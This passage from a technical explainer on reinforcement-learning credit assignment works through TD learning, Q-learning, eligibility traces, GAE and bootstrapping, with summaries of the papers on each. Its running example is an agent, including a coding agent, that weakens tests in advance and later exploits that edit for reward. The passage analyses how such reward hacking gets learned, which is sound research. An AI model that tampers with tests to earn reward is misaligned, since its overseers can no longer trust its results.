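Suppose the critic has learned the true values under the starting policy, 0.99 for the starting state and 1.9 for p1 to p9. The TD error for preparing is then −0.1 + 1.9 − 0.99 = 0.81. This is exactly its advantage, and the learner can compute it at step 1, before it knows whether the exploit will follow. The two methods assign credit in prepared episodes as follows:

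| Action | Full return, exploit follows | Full return, honest task follows | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | 8.91 | −0.09 | 0.81 in both cases |
| Each of steps 1 to 8 | 8.91 | −0.09 | 0 in both cases |
| Last action | 8.91 | −0.09 | 8.1 for the exploit, −0.9 for the honest task |

The TD errors in each episode add up to the return minus the baseline, so an accurate critic divides among the actions the credit that REINFORCE gives in full to each one. The average update to the preparing parameter is still 0.081, but its variance falls from 0.64 to about 0.047.

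Sutton gives a similar example from a board game. A player reaches a new position, which leads to one that has lost 90 per cent of past games, but the player happens to win. A method that learns from outcomes associates the new position with winning, while a TD method rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. A prepared episode that ends in the honest task is the reverse case, because the agent passes through a valuable state but gets an ordinary final result.

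This credit is accurate only if the critic's estimates are. Suppose the agent has prepared 50 times in 500 episodes and the critic has learned with α = 0.1. On average, the critic's estimate is about 0.11 for p1 but about 0.81 for the starting state, which depends mostly on episodes without preparation. The TD error for preparing is then about −0.8, a bias that full returns do not have, and the actor learns to avoid preparing.

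Arjona-Medina and colleagues' own method, RUDDER, trains a model on complete episodes to predict the return, then rewards each action with the change in the prediction. In their grid-world example, the agent needs a key to open a treasure room, and picking up the key earns a large reward at once because it makes the treasure more likely. With perfect predictions in the ten-step example, preparing would earn 1.8, the irrelevant actions nothing and the exploit 8.1, which add up to the actual return of 9.9. The value no longer has to travel back step by step, but the model must first learn from complete episodes that preparation raises the return.

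### SARSA and Q-learning

A learner can also choose actions directly from a table of action values. *SARSA* updates the value of an action towards the reward plus the value of the action that the agent takes next:

Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) ← Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) + α[rₜ + γQ̂(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)]

The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there:

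Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) ← Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) + α[rₜ + γ maxₐ Q̂(sₜ₊₁,a) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)]

*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that SARSA estimates values under the current policy, while Q-learning estimates those under the optimal policy. Under the starting policy, SARSA's value for preparing approaches 1.8. SARSA has the same 1 per cent threshold as REINFORCE.

Q-learning's value for preparing converges to −0.1 + 10 = 9.9 however rarely the agent exploits, as long as it keeps trying every action. Its value for skipping converges to 1, because the best action at u9 is then the honest task. Preparing is therefore eventually worth 8.9 more than skipping, even if the agent exploits in only one of every thousand prepared episodes.

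The agent still has to discover the exploit. If entries start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first exploit raises the exploit's entry to 1, about the value of the honest task, and the second raises it to 1.9. From then on, the maximum at p9 reflects the exploit, and every prepared episode carries that value further back, even when the agent does the honest task. Two exploits are enough to make preparing eventually look better than skipping, but the value still moves back slowly, and an agent that prefers skipping in the meantime will seldom visit the prepared states.

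### Overestimation

Taking the maximum also introduces error. If two actions are equally good and their estimates contain independent random errors, the larger estimate is too high on average, by 0.56σ if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Q-learning includes this excess in the target for the previous step, where another maximum can add to it.

Bootstrapping from the highest estimated action value can make a useless preparation look worthwhile. Suppose there is no exploit, so preparing only lowers the return by 0.1, and the agent chooses between two equivalent actions at each of steps 1 to 8. The agent rarely visits the prepared states, so their estimates have errors of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the unprepared ones. If the errors are independent from step to step, the overestimate over eight steps is about 1.35 on the prepared path and 0.45 on the other. Preparing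 then appears better by 0.8, although it is actually worse by 0.1. The agent can correct the mistake by preparing more often and improving its estimates, unless it is restricted to stored episodes.

*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual correction, which is to learn two sets of action values and use one to choose the next action and the other to value it. If their errors are independent, the second set does not systematically overrate the actions that the first overrates, so in this example the average excess disappears. The estimates are still noisy, so preparing can still look better by chance. When each state has only one action, Q-learning reduces to TD learning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its lower bound on the data Q-learning needs does not apply to that case.

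## What do multi-step returns and eligibility traces change?

With a step size of 0.1, TD(0) needs 97 passes along the same path to give the preparatory action half of the exploit's value, while a Monte Carlo learner needs 7. Multi-step returns and eligibility traces fall between the two. Multi-step returns add up several observed rewards before relying on the critic, and eligibility traces spread each TD error over many earlier steps.

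### The n-step return

An *n-step return* adds up the next n rewards and uses the critic's estimate for everything after them:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV̂(sₜ₊ₙ)

At n = 1, the n-step return is the TD(0) target. If n reaches the end of the episode, it is the full Monte Carlo return, which uses no value estimate.

Suppose again that the agent always prepares and then exploits. With n = 5, the reward of 10 directly updates the entry for p5, which in turn updates the entry for preparing. The exploit's contribution to the entry for preparing reaches half its final size after 97 passes at n = 1, 37 at n = 3, 17 at n = 5 and 7 at n = 10.

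*Eligibility Traces*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, states that the worst error of the expected n-step return is at most γⁿ times the worst error of the critic. At γ = 0.9 and n = 5, this reduces the worst error by at least about 41 per cent. Without discounting, the bound guarantees only that the worst error is no larger than the critic's. The drawback is that the learner has to wait n steps before it can update.

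### Cutting off a return with and without an estimate

A five-step return from step 0 stops adding rewards before the exploit at step 9, but it still includes the exploit through the critic's estimate for p5. An older name for the n-step return, the "corrected n-step truncated return", refers to this use of the estimate to correct for the missing rewards. With an accurate critic, the target for preparing is 1.8 for every n from 1 to 9.

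If the learner adds up five rewards and leaves out the critic's estimate, the target for preparing is −0.1 and the target for skipping is 0. More data can't correct this, since the exploit's reward never enters the calculation. Including the estimate makes no difference while the critic is new and outputs zero everywhere, but it changes the target once the critic has learned something about the prepared states.

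The distinction matters in *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that collects experience in segments of fixed length. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, explain that PPO has to cut off its sums at the end of a segment. The cut-off is bootstrapped because the last TD error in the segment includes the critic's estimate for the next state. If a segment ends between preparation and exploit, all the credit for preparing depends on that estimate. If the code treats the end of the segment as the end of the episode, it sets the estimate to zero and the credit is lost. *MONA* deliberately cuts off the return after one step and replaces the critic's estimate with an overseer's judgement.

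### The λ-return

Instead of choosing one n, a learner can average the n-step returns for every n. The *λ-return* gives each one λ times the weight of the one before:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. All n-step returns that reach the end of the episode equal the full return, so their weights are added together. For the action at step 0 of the ten-step example, these weights total λ⁹. The average equals the TD(0) target at λ = 0 and the full return at λ = 1.

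A second formula shows how the λ-return distributes credit. The error of an n-step return is a sum of TD errors, because every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ − V̂(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₜ₊ₙ₋₁

The TD error i steps later, δₜ₊ᵢ, appears in every n-step return with n greater than i. The weights of those returns add up to λⁱ, so

Gₜ^λ − V̂(sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

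This is the *forward view*, in which the learner updates each state's estimate using the TD errors that follow, so it has to wait for them.

### The trace and the backward view

The *backward view* produces the same updates without the wait. The learner keeps an *eligibility trace* z(s) for every state, which records how recently the agent was there. At each step it multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then updates every state in proportion to its trace:

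V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + αδₜz(s)

This algorithm is Sutton's TD(λ). With a neural network, the trace is a vector with one entry per weight, and the learner adds the gradient of V̂(sₜ) to it instead of 1.

The last three steps of the ten-step example show that the views agree. Suppose a partly trained critic values p7 at 1, p8 at 2 and p9 at 4, the agent exploits for a reward of 10, and λ = 0.5. The forward view gives:

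- for p7, a λ-return of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5, which is 3.5 above the estimate
- for p8, a λ-return of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, which is 5 above the estimate
- for p9, a λ-return of 10, which is 6 above the estimate

In the backward view, the three TD errors are 2 − 1 = 1, 4 − 2 = 2 and 10 − 4 = 6. The learner multiplies each by the current traces:

| Step | TD error | Credit to p7 | Credit to p8 | Credit to p9 |
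|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | | |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | |
| 9 | 6 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |

In general, the totals match exactly only if the critic's estimates stay fixed until the episode ends. Here they would match even with immediate updates, because no state recurs. In a neural network, each update also changes the estimates for later states, so the match is only approximate.

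### How far one rewarded episode reaches

Now let all estimates start at zero, and let the agent prepare and exploit once. The TD error is −0.1 at step 0, zero at steps 1 to 8 and 10 at step 9. By then the trace for preparing has decayed to λ⁹, so its entry changes by α(−0.1 + 10λ⁹). With α = 0.1:

| λ | Share of the final TD error | Change after the first pass | Passes to half the exploit's value |
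|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | −0.008 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 7 |

When λ is above about 0.6, the first exploit is enough to make the estimate for preparing positive.

The last column comes from extending the coin-tossing formula for TD(0). Under TD(0), the credit takes ten heads to reach preparing. With a trace, each of the nine steps back from p9 requires another head only with probability 1 − λ. At λ = 0.9, the credit therefore takes 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 heads on average instead of 10.

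*Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) illustrates the difference with an agent that wanders across a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right and sometimes earns a reward at the end. The first reward came in the seventh episode. TD(0) updated only the last state, while TD(λ) updated that episode's whole path. A third method, which replaces the trace with a learned average of the traces that lead to the current state, also updated paths from earlier, unrewarded episodes. This method could credit other ways of preparing for the same exploit if they lead to a shared state.

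### When a state recurs

The trace described so far is an *accumulating trace*, which grows by 1 at every visit to a state. A *replacing trace* is reset to 1 at each visit. The two are identical in the ten-step example but can differ when the agent revisits a state. Suppose a coding agent edits a test file once, then reaches the same error state five times before it exploits the edit. With λ and γ both at 1, the accumulating trace gives the error state five times as much of the final TD error as the state in which the agent made the edit, while the replacing trace gives both states the same amount.

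Singh and Sutton (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces*, analysed accumulating and replacing traces for λ = 1, without discounting and with updates only at the end of each episode. If the learner goes through the same set of episodes repeatedly, its estimate of a state's value converges to the average return over all visits to that state with accumulating traces, and over only the first visit in each episode with replacing traces. They proved that the accumulating-trace estimate is biased, while the replacing-trace estimate is unbiased and has a lower mean squared error in the long run.

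For example, suppose an agent earns 1 at each step in a state and then leaves with probability ½, so the state's true value is 2. If the agent stays for L steps, the return from the first visit is L, which averages 2. The returns from all visits are L, L − 1, ..., 1, and their mean, (L + 1)/2, averages only 1.5. After one episode, the all-visit estimate is biased but still has the smaller mean squared error, 0.75 against 2, because it varies less. As the number of episodes N grows, its bias shrinks, but its mean squared error approaches 3/N, compared with 2/N for the first-visit estimate.

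Singh and Sutton also found that replacing traces improved learning and made it less sensitive to parameter settings on Mountain-Car, a continuous-state control task that their proofs do not cover.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The same averaging works for a policy gradient. REINFORCE with a critic as baseline credits an action with Gₜ − V̂(sₜ), and a one-step actor-critic credits it with δₜ. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the k-step versions in between:

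Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Gₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − V̂(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

Averaging these with the weights of the λ-return gives *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The policy update then uses Âₜ as the credit for each action:

∇J(θ) ≈ E[Σₜ Âₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Elelimy and colleagues note that Âₜ is identical to the error of the λ-return. Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work and present their analysis of it as new. The policy can also have its own trace, which accumulates ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), so a TD error at step 9 immediately changes the probability of preparing.

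The effect of λ depends on the critic. With an accurate critic, the TD error for preparing equals its advantage of 0.81, and the later TD errors average zero. GAE therefore credits preparing with 0.81 on average at every λ, and a larger λ only adds noise from the last step.

Now suppose the critic outputs zero everywhere. The average credit is −0.1 + 1.9λ⁹ for preparing and 0.9λ⁹ for skipping, so preparing leads by λ⁹ − 0.1 instead of the true 0.9:

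| λ | Lead of preparing, accurate critic | Noise in preparing's credit, accurate critic (standard deviation) | Lead of preparing, zero critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.70 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.90 |

With an ignorant critic, preparing looks worse than skipping when λ is below about 0.77. The last column also applies to any critic that gives prepared and unprepared states the same value at each step, no matter how accurate its estimates are on average.

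With a zero critic, λ has exactly the effect of a discount, so 0.77 is also the discount below which preparing stops being worthwhile. In general, Schulman and colleagues explain, a γ below 1 biases the gradient however good the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They also consider bias more harmful than variance, because more data reduces variance but can't stop a biased method from settling on a poor policy.

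### Does credit have to favour recent steps?

Exponential decay gives the most credit to the latest actions, which seems wrong for a preparatory action. If the designer knew that an exploit earns its reward nine steps after the preparatory action, the learner could update each state using only the TD error from nine steps later.

Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, show that updating a state with a delayed TD error can make value estimates diverge. They tested a version of TD(0) that updates each state with the TD error from the next step, on a problem with two states and no rewards. The agent stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and otherwise moves to the other, and γ is 0.9. Both true values are zero, but unless the two estimates start out equal, they move ever further from zero. The gap between them grows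 by about 21 per cent with each full expected update. The delayed TD error is the difference between a two-step and a one-step return, so the one-step return has a negative weight, which can enlarge errors instead of shrinking them.

They prove that a learner with a table avoids this problem if the weights on successive TD errors never increase and the first weight is 1. With these weights, the target is always an n-step return or a weighted average of n-step returns, and the method converges to the correct values under standard conditions on step sizes. These results assume that the episodes come from the policy being evaluated.

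The weights do not have to decay smoothly, however. Daley and colleagues compared several patterns of weights on a 19-state random walk, matched to have about the same expected rate of convergence. At large step sizes, weights that fell in steps did better than a smooth decay, and weights that dropped to zero after 10 or 20 steps did worse. They attribute both results to the long tail of small weights on distant TD errors. At a delay of 20 steps, the smooth decay in their test gave a weight of 0.12, and the most step-like pattern gave 0.18. The task is small, but the results suggest that a long tail helps distant preparatory actions whether or not the decay is smooth.

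*Eligibility Traces*, a Stanford slide set with the same title as the Texas one, reports that intermediate values of both n and λ gave the lowest error over the first ten episodes on a similar walk.

### Traces in deep networks

For years, most deep reinforcement learning used the forward view with stored experience. *Adaptive and Multiple Time-scale Eligibility Traces for Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one obstacle to the backward view. A trace adds up gradients from different steps as if they all came from the same parameters, but the network changes after every update. The paper proposes making old gradients decay faster the more they diverge from current ones.

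Ordinary TD updates can also diverge with neural networks. To address this, Elelimy and colleagues derived corrected updates for the forward and backward views, using a second network that learns to predict the TD error. PPO with the corrected forward view clearly beat standard PPO on two simulated robot tasks and matched it on two others. Their corrected backward view, QRC(λ), beat two earlier trace methods on all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

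Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examine the optimiser, the part of the training program that sets a separate, changing step size for each weight. The usual approach multiplies the whole trace by the current step size. Suppose the step size for the weights behind preparing is 0.1 at step 0 and 0.01 by step 9. When the exploit pays off, preparing gets a tenth of the update that the forward view would give it. Elelimy and White prove that the two views agree only if each gradient is multiplied by the step size of its own time step before it enters the trace.

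The standard optimiser Adam can't satisfy this condition exactly. In the forward view, its step size at step 0 depends on the λ-return's error, which includes TD errors that have not happened yet. A replacement called FSD computes step sizes from only the gradients of the value function and the policy.

They tested an actor-critic with traces and FSD on seven simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per method. It matched or beat PPO on most tasks without storing past experience, though PPO did better on Walker2d. With Adam applied in the usual way, the same actor-critic failed to learn the Humanoid task. On MinAtar, Q-learning with traces and FSD beat an earlier method that also stored no experience in all five games. Against DQN, a standard Q-learning method that replays stored experience, it scored higher in one game, about the same in two and lower in two.

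These experiments measured total reward, so they can't show how much credit reached any particular early action. The robot experiments also used λ = 0.8, which passes only about 1 per cent of a TD error back to an action 20 steps earlier. Over the thousands of tokens in a language model's episode, practically nothing would remain.

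## When does bootstrapping beat full returns, and when does it mislead?

Bootstrapping gives better estimates than full returns when episodes that begin differently pass through the same states, because the learner can then combine their data. It misleads when the critic can't distinguish between states that lead to different rewards. Whether it helps estimate the value of a preparatory action therefore depends on how many routes lead to the prepared state and whether the critic can distinguish that state from others.

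### A hundred web pages and one checkout

*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains the benefit of bootstrapping with an online shop that tests 100 designs of a web page. The shop shows each visitor one design at random. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, which is the same for everyone, and a few of those buy. A sale earns a reward of 1, so the value of a design is the probability that a visitor who sees it buys.

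The Monte Carlo estimate for a design is the share of its visitors who bought. If 10 per cent of visitors click and 5 per cent of those buy, 10,000 visitors to one design produce about 50 sales. TD learning estimates the value of the checkout page from everyone who reached it, whichever design they saw, then multiplies this by the design's click rate. With 100 designs and 10,000 visitors to each, the checkout estimate uses data from about 100,000 visits and 5,000 sales.

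A prepared state can play the same role as the checkout. Suppose a coding agent can weaken the tests in 100 different ways, each with a reward of −0.1, and all of them lead to p1. The agent still prepares in a tenth of its episodes, so it uses each route in one episode in a thousand. To estimate one route's value with a standard error of 0.3, a learner that relies on full returns needs 81 episodes with that route, which takes about 81,000 episodes in all. A TD learner can estimate the value of p1 from any 81 prepared episodes, which takes about 810 episodes in all. It then needs only one trial of a route to estimate that route's value.

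These figures are for *batch TD*, in which the learner goes over its stored episodes until every estimate equals the average of its targets. The slow movement of value from step to step therefore does not affect the comparison.

### The pooling coefficient

Cheikhi and Russo measure the benefit exactly for a table of values. Let N(s′) be the number of visits to state s′ in an episode, and let N(s→s′) count only the visits that come after a visit to s. The *coupling coefficient* is the share of visits to s′ that came through s:

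C(s,s′) = E[N(s→s′)] / E[N(s′)]

The *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient* C(s) is a weighted average of C(s,s′) over the states that can follow s, including s itself. The weight of each state is proportional to

E[N(s′) | s₀ = s] × Var[r + V(next state) | s′]

A state therefore counts heavily if the agent often reaches it from s and if the next step from it is unpredictable. The theorem states that, as the number of episodes grows,

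(mean squared error of TD) / (mean squared error of Monte Carlo) → C(s)

In the shop example, about 4.5 per cent of the weight is on whether the visitor clicks, and only the design's own visitors provide data on that. The rest is on whether the visitor buys, and each design supplies a hundredth of the data on that. C(s) is therefore about 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.055, and TD's squared error is about 18 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. In the example with 100 ways to prepare, all the randomness comes at p9, so C(s) is 0.01 and TD's squared error is 100 times smaller.

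C(s) can't exceed 1, so with enough data batch TD is never worse than Monte Carlo under these assumptions, but it may be no better. The original ten-step example has only one way to prepare, so every visit to p9 comes through it, C(s) = 1, and the two methods give identical estimates. The actor-critic updates described earlier had low variance because the critic already had the true values. Learning those values with a table of states takes as many prepared episodes as learning directly from returns.

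### Comparing two actions

A policy update depends on the difference in value between actions, and sharing states helps even more with estimating that difference. Suppose one way of weakening the tests has a reward of −0.1 and another −0.2. TD adds the same estimate of p1's value to both, so any error in that estimate cancels, and one trial of each route gives the difference of 0.1 exactly. Each full return also includes the noise in the final reward, which has a standard deviation of 2.7, so the learner needs about 13,000 episodes with each route to estimate the difference with a standard error of a third of its size.

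Cheikhi and Russo express this through the *trajectory crossing time* H(s,s′). Imagine pairing episodes that start in s with episodes that start in s′, so that they share a state as early as possible. H(s,s′) is the average number of steps before both episodes in a pair have visited a common state, though they need not visit it at the same moment. With n episodes, where n is large, TD's mean squared error for V(s) − V(s′) is at most

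(1/n) × 2σ²ₘₐₓ H(s,s′) / min(P(s), P(s′))

Here P(s) is the probability that an episode visits s, and σ²ₘₐₓ is the largest variance that any single step contributes. If no episode visits both states, the Monte Carlo error is at least

(1/n) × σ²ₘᵢₙ [E(T|s)/P(s) + E(T|s′)/P(s′)]

where T is the number of steps to the end and σ²ₘᵢₙ is the smallest variance of a single step. The Monte Carlo error thus grows with the full length of the episode, while TD's bound grows only with the crossing time. The Monte Carlo bound is zero in the ten-step example, where most steps are not random, but it matters in environments where every step adds noise.

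To test this, Cheikhi and Russo simulated a random process with five states at each step, noisy rewards and a horizon of 120 steps. With 2,000 episodes, TD's squared error in estimating a starting state's value was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. Its squared error in estimating the difference in value between two starting states was up to 100 times smaller. The pooling coefficient would predict the factor of 5 if each of the five starting states supplied a fifth of the later visits. Monte Carlo's error for the difference grew in proportion to the horizon, while TD's stayed constant.

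In a second simulation, 20-step episodes followed separate paths up to a chosen step and then shared the rest. TD's advantage over Monte Carlo shrank as the paths merged later, and when they met only at the end, the two methods' estimates were identical. The same applies to preparing and skipping in the ten-step example, because the paths p1 to p9 and u1 to u9 never meet. A short crossing time helps a learner choose between ways of preparing, but not decide whether to prepare at all.

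TD also loses its advantage over Monte Carlo if the state records how the agent got there. If the shop stores a separate value for "checkout, after design 37", only visitors who saw design 37 contribute to that value, and TD again gives the same estimate as Monte Carlo. The same is true of a language model whose state is all the text so far, unless its critic generalises across similar histories. Shared states also let an agent combine parts of different episodes into a new strategy.

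### Variance in a critic that keeps learning

Unlike batch TD, which stops once it has fitted its data, the learner that Pan and Schölkopf analyse keeps updating on new data. In each round of their model, it samples several short stretches of experience from every state, then updates all the values together. They prove that the variance of its estimates settles at or below that of Monte Carlo estimates from the same number of episodes per state, however many steps each target covers.

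The variances are equal when all the stretches from a state end in the same state. If the learner averages eight targets that all use the critic's estimate for p2, and that estimate is 0.5 too high, all eight targets are too high by the same amount, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. If the eight stretches end in different states where the critic's errors are largely independent, averaging cancels much of the error.

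Pan and Schölkopf showed this on a loop of eight states, where each action earns either +¼ or −¼. When the agent always moved to the next state, TD ended with the same error as Monte Carlo, whether its targets covered 4, 16 or 64 steps. When the agent had a 25 per cent chance of staying put at each step, TD's error fell, although the Monte Carlo variance did not change. The randomness helped because it gave the learner a wider range of states to bootstrap from. The ten-step example has no such randomness between preparation and exploit.

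A *control variate* can remove noise even there. This is a quantity with a known average, which the learner subtracts from a noisy estimate to cancel part of its variation. Advantages average zero under the policy, so subtracting the advantage of each later action leaves the expected return unchanged. In the ten-step example, subtracting the last action's advantage from the return after preparing gives

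- 9.9 − 8.1 = 1.8 if the agent exploits
- 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8 if it does the honest task

Both equal the true value of preparing, and all the variance is gone.

The learner doesn't know the advantages beforehand, but *direct advantage estimation* (DAE) fits them together with the values. It uses the policy's known probabilities to make the average advantage in each state zero. In the ten-step example, one prepared episode of each kind gives

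- V + A(exploit) = 9.9
- V + A(honest) = 0.9
- 0.1 × A(exploit) + 0.9 × A(honest) = 0

Bootstrapping gives the solution V = 1.8 from two prepared episodes, whereas full returns needed 81 for a rough estimate. The agent must still find the exploit first, which takes 100 episodes on average under the starting policy.

DAE can remove only the noise that comes from the agent's own choices. When Pan and Schölkopf randomly withheld a fifth of the rewards, even perfect knowledge of the advantages would have left 20 per cent of the Monte Carlo variance. Their proofs for TD assume that the learner samples its data independently of its current estimates, which is not true of an agent that learns as it moves through its own episodes. Their result for DAE also assumes large samples.

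Concern about variance also influenced the design of the reward model in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). The model predicts whether a robot will complete its task. Final outcomes and ideal TD targets train it toward the same probability, but the TD targets vary less in the middle of an episode. On LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, the TD-trained predictions were substantially more consistent over time. This measure may favour TD, because agreement between successive predictions is close to what TD trains for.

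### When the critic cannot tell that the agent prepared

Pooling data at the checkout is safe only if everyone who reaches it is equally likely to buy. If some designs attract more serious buyers, TD still uses the same checkout value for every design, which biases its estimates.

The same problem arises if the critic's input includes the step number but not whether the test file has changed. The critic then assigns p1 and u1 the same value, their average of 1, and does the same for every later pair. The TD error for preparing is −0.1 + 1 − 0.99 = −0.09, whereas full returns credit it with +0.81.

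The missing value appears at step 9. After preparing, the final reward exceeds the critic's estimate by 1.9 − 1 = 0.9 on average, and an eligibility trace passes a fraction λ⁹ of this back to step 0. The expected credit for preparing is therefore −0.09 + 0.9λ⁹, and for skipping it is 0.01 − 0.1λ⁹:

| λ | Credit for preparing | Credit for skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
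| 0.9 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.09 |

Preparing gets positive credit only if λ is above about 0.77, the same threshold as for a critic that outputs zero everywhere. More data can't correct the one-step estimate, because the critic has already learned the right average for the states as represented in its input. With few episodes, TD still estimates the value of preparing more accurately, because full returns are so noisy. After about nine prepared episodes, full returns have the smaller expected squared error, and the gap keeps widening.

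The consequences are larger if the policy can't distinguish p9 from u9 either. Let p again be the probability of preparing. At step 9 the exploit then earns 10p on average, and the honest task earns 1. Full returns make preparing more common, so p rises above 0.1 and the exploit becomes the better choice. Preparing and exploiting then raise each other's expected return, and the agent can learn to do both every time without remembering whether it prepared. One-step TD makes preparing less common, so the exploit soon earns less than the honest task, and the agent stops preparing and exploiting.

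*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect such hidden information. One-step TD assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant to the future, whereas Monte Carlo estimation does not. The *λ-discrepancy* is the difference between the values a learner obtains with two settings of λ. Allen and colleagues prove that this discrepancy is zero whenever the agent observes the full state, and almost always non-zero in a broad class of problems where the agent doesn't.

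Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the far end. The corridor squares all look alike, so an agent without memory no longer has the clue when it reaches the junction. They trained agents with recurrent networks, which can carry information from step to step, and added the discrepancy to the training loss. These agents often did significantly better than similar agents trained without the extra loss, and never did worse.

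In the ten-step example, the critic that can't tell whether the agent prepared estimates the value of preparing as 0.9 with λ = 0 and 1.8 with λ = 1. This difference is a clear warning, but it appears only in the action values. Both settings give 0.99 for the starting state and 1 for every later state, so comparing only state values would reveal no discrepancy. The problem would disappear if the agent remembered whether it had prepared.

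### Experiments with delayed, sparse and noisy rewards

In *TD or Not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) compared Monte Carlo and TD targets in deep networks. Their agent explored a three-dimensional maze in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. Its health declined steadily, and it earned a reward of 1 for each health kit it collected. The Monte Carlo learner summed rewards over a fixed window of at most 32 steps and never bootstrapped. The TD learners were Q-learning and A3C, an actor-critic method, each with 5-step and 20-step returns. The researchers trained each method three times, for 60 million steps each time.

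The main tests changed one property of the reward at a time:

- **Delay.** With a delay of 2 steps between collecting a kit and its effect, scores fell by 8 to 12 per cent for the Monte Carlo and 20-step learners, and by 30 to 40 per cent for the 5-step learners. At 8 steps, the former lost 30 to 70 per cent and the latter could hardly survive to the end of an episode. At 32 steps every method failed. The Monte Carlo learner did best throughout.
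- **Sparsity.** With only 2 kits in the maze instead of 16, an agent moving at random found one every 6,440 steps on average. The Monte Carlo learner matched 20-step Q-learning and beat the others, even though a human player needed about 44 steps between kits, more than the 32-step window.
- **Noise.** When the reward was the change in health, which is noisier, the Monte Carlo learner stayed within 1 per cent of its earlier score. The TD learners did significantly worse, especially with 5-step returns.

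The Monte Carlo learner did much worse when the episode ended with the first kit, scoring 43 against 76 for 20-step Q-learning. Amiranashvili and colleagues explain that only one of its updates per episode included the final reward. This weakness matters when an exploit comes at the very end. TD also did better in simple grid worlds, and Q-learning did better with 20-step returns than with shorter or much longer ones. The good Monte Carlo results therefore depend on a limited window, which leaves out any later exploit.

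The delay test only partly resembles the problem of learning a preparatory action. Once the agent had collected a kit, the reward arrived whatever it did next, so it did not have to learn a second action. The network also received only the current image and measurements, which did not show that a reward was coming. This missing information may explain the poor results with 5-step returns as much as the delay does.

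Amiranashvili and colleagues thought that Monte Carlo targets worked well mainly because they train better visual features. To check this, they trained a network's vision layers with either Monte Carlo targets or 20-step Q-learning, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on a combat task. Agents scored 32 to 35 with the Monte Carlo vision layers and 18 to 20 with the Q-learning ones.

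### Small errors over long horizons

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) found that one-step bootstrapping has trouble even without images or hidden information. The test was a "combination lock", a line of states in which the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The learner observed the exact state and trained on stored data that covered every state and action. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, Q-learning's performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets. The TD errors were similar, but the one-step value estimates were much further from the true values.

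Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show why in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*. The *Bellman residual* of a state is the difference between its estimated value and its average one-step target. When the agent follows a fixed path, the error in a state's estimated value is exactly the sum of the residuals from that state to the end of the path. The typical error grows with the square root of the distance to the end if the residuals are random, average zero and are only weakly correlated, but in proportion to the distance if they all have the same sign.

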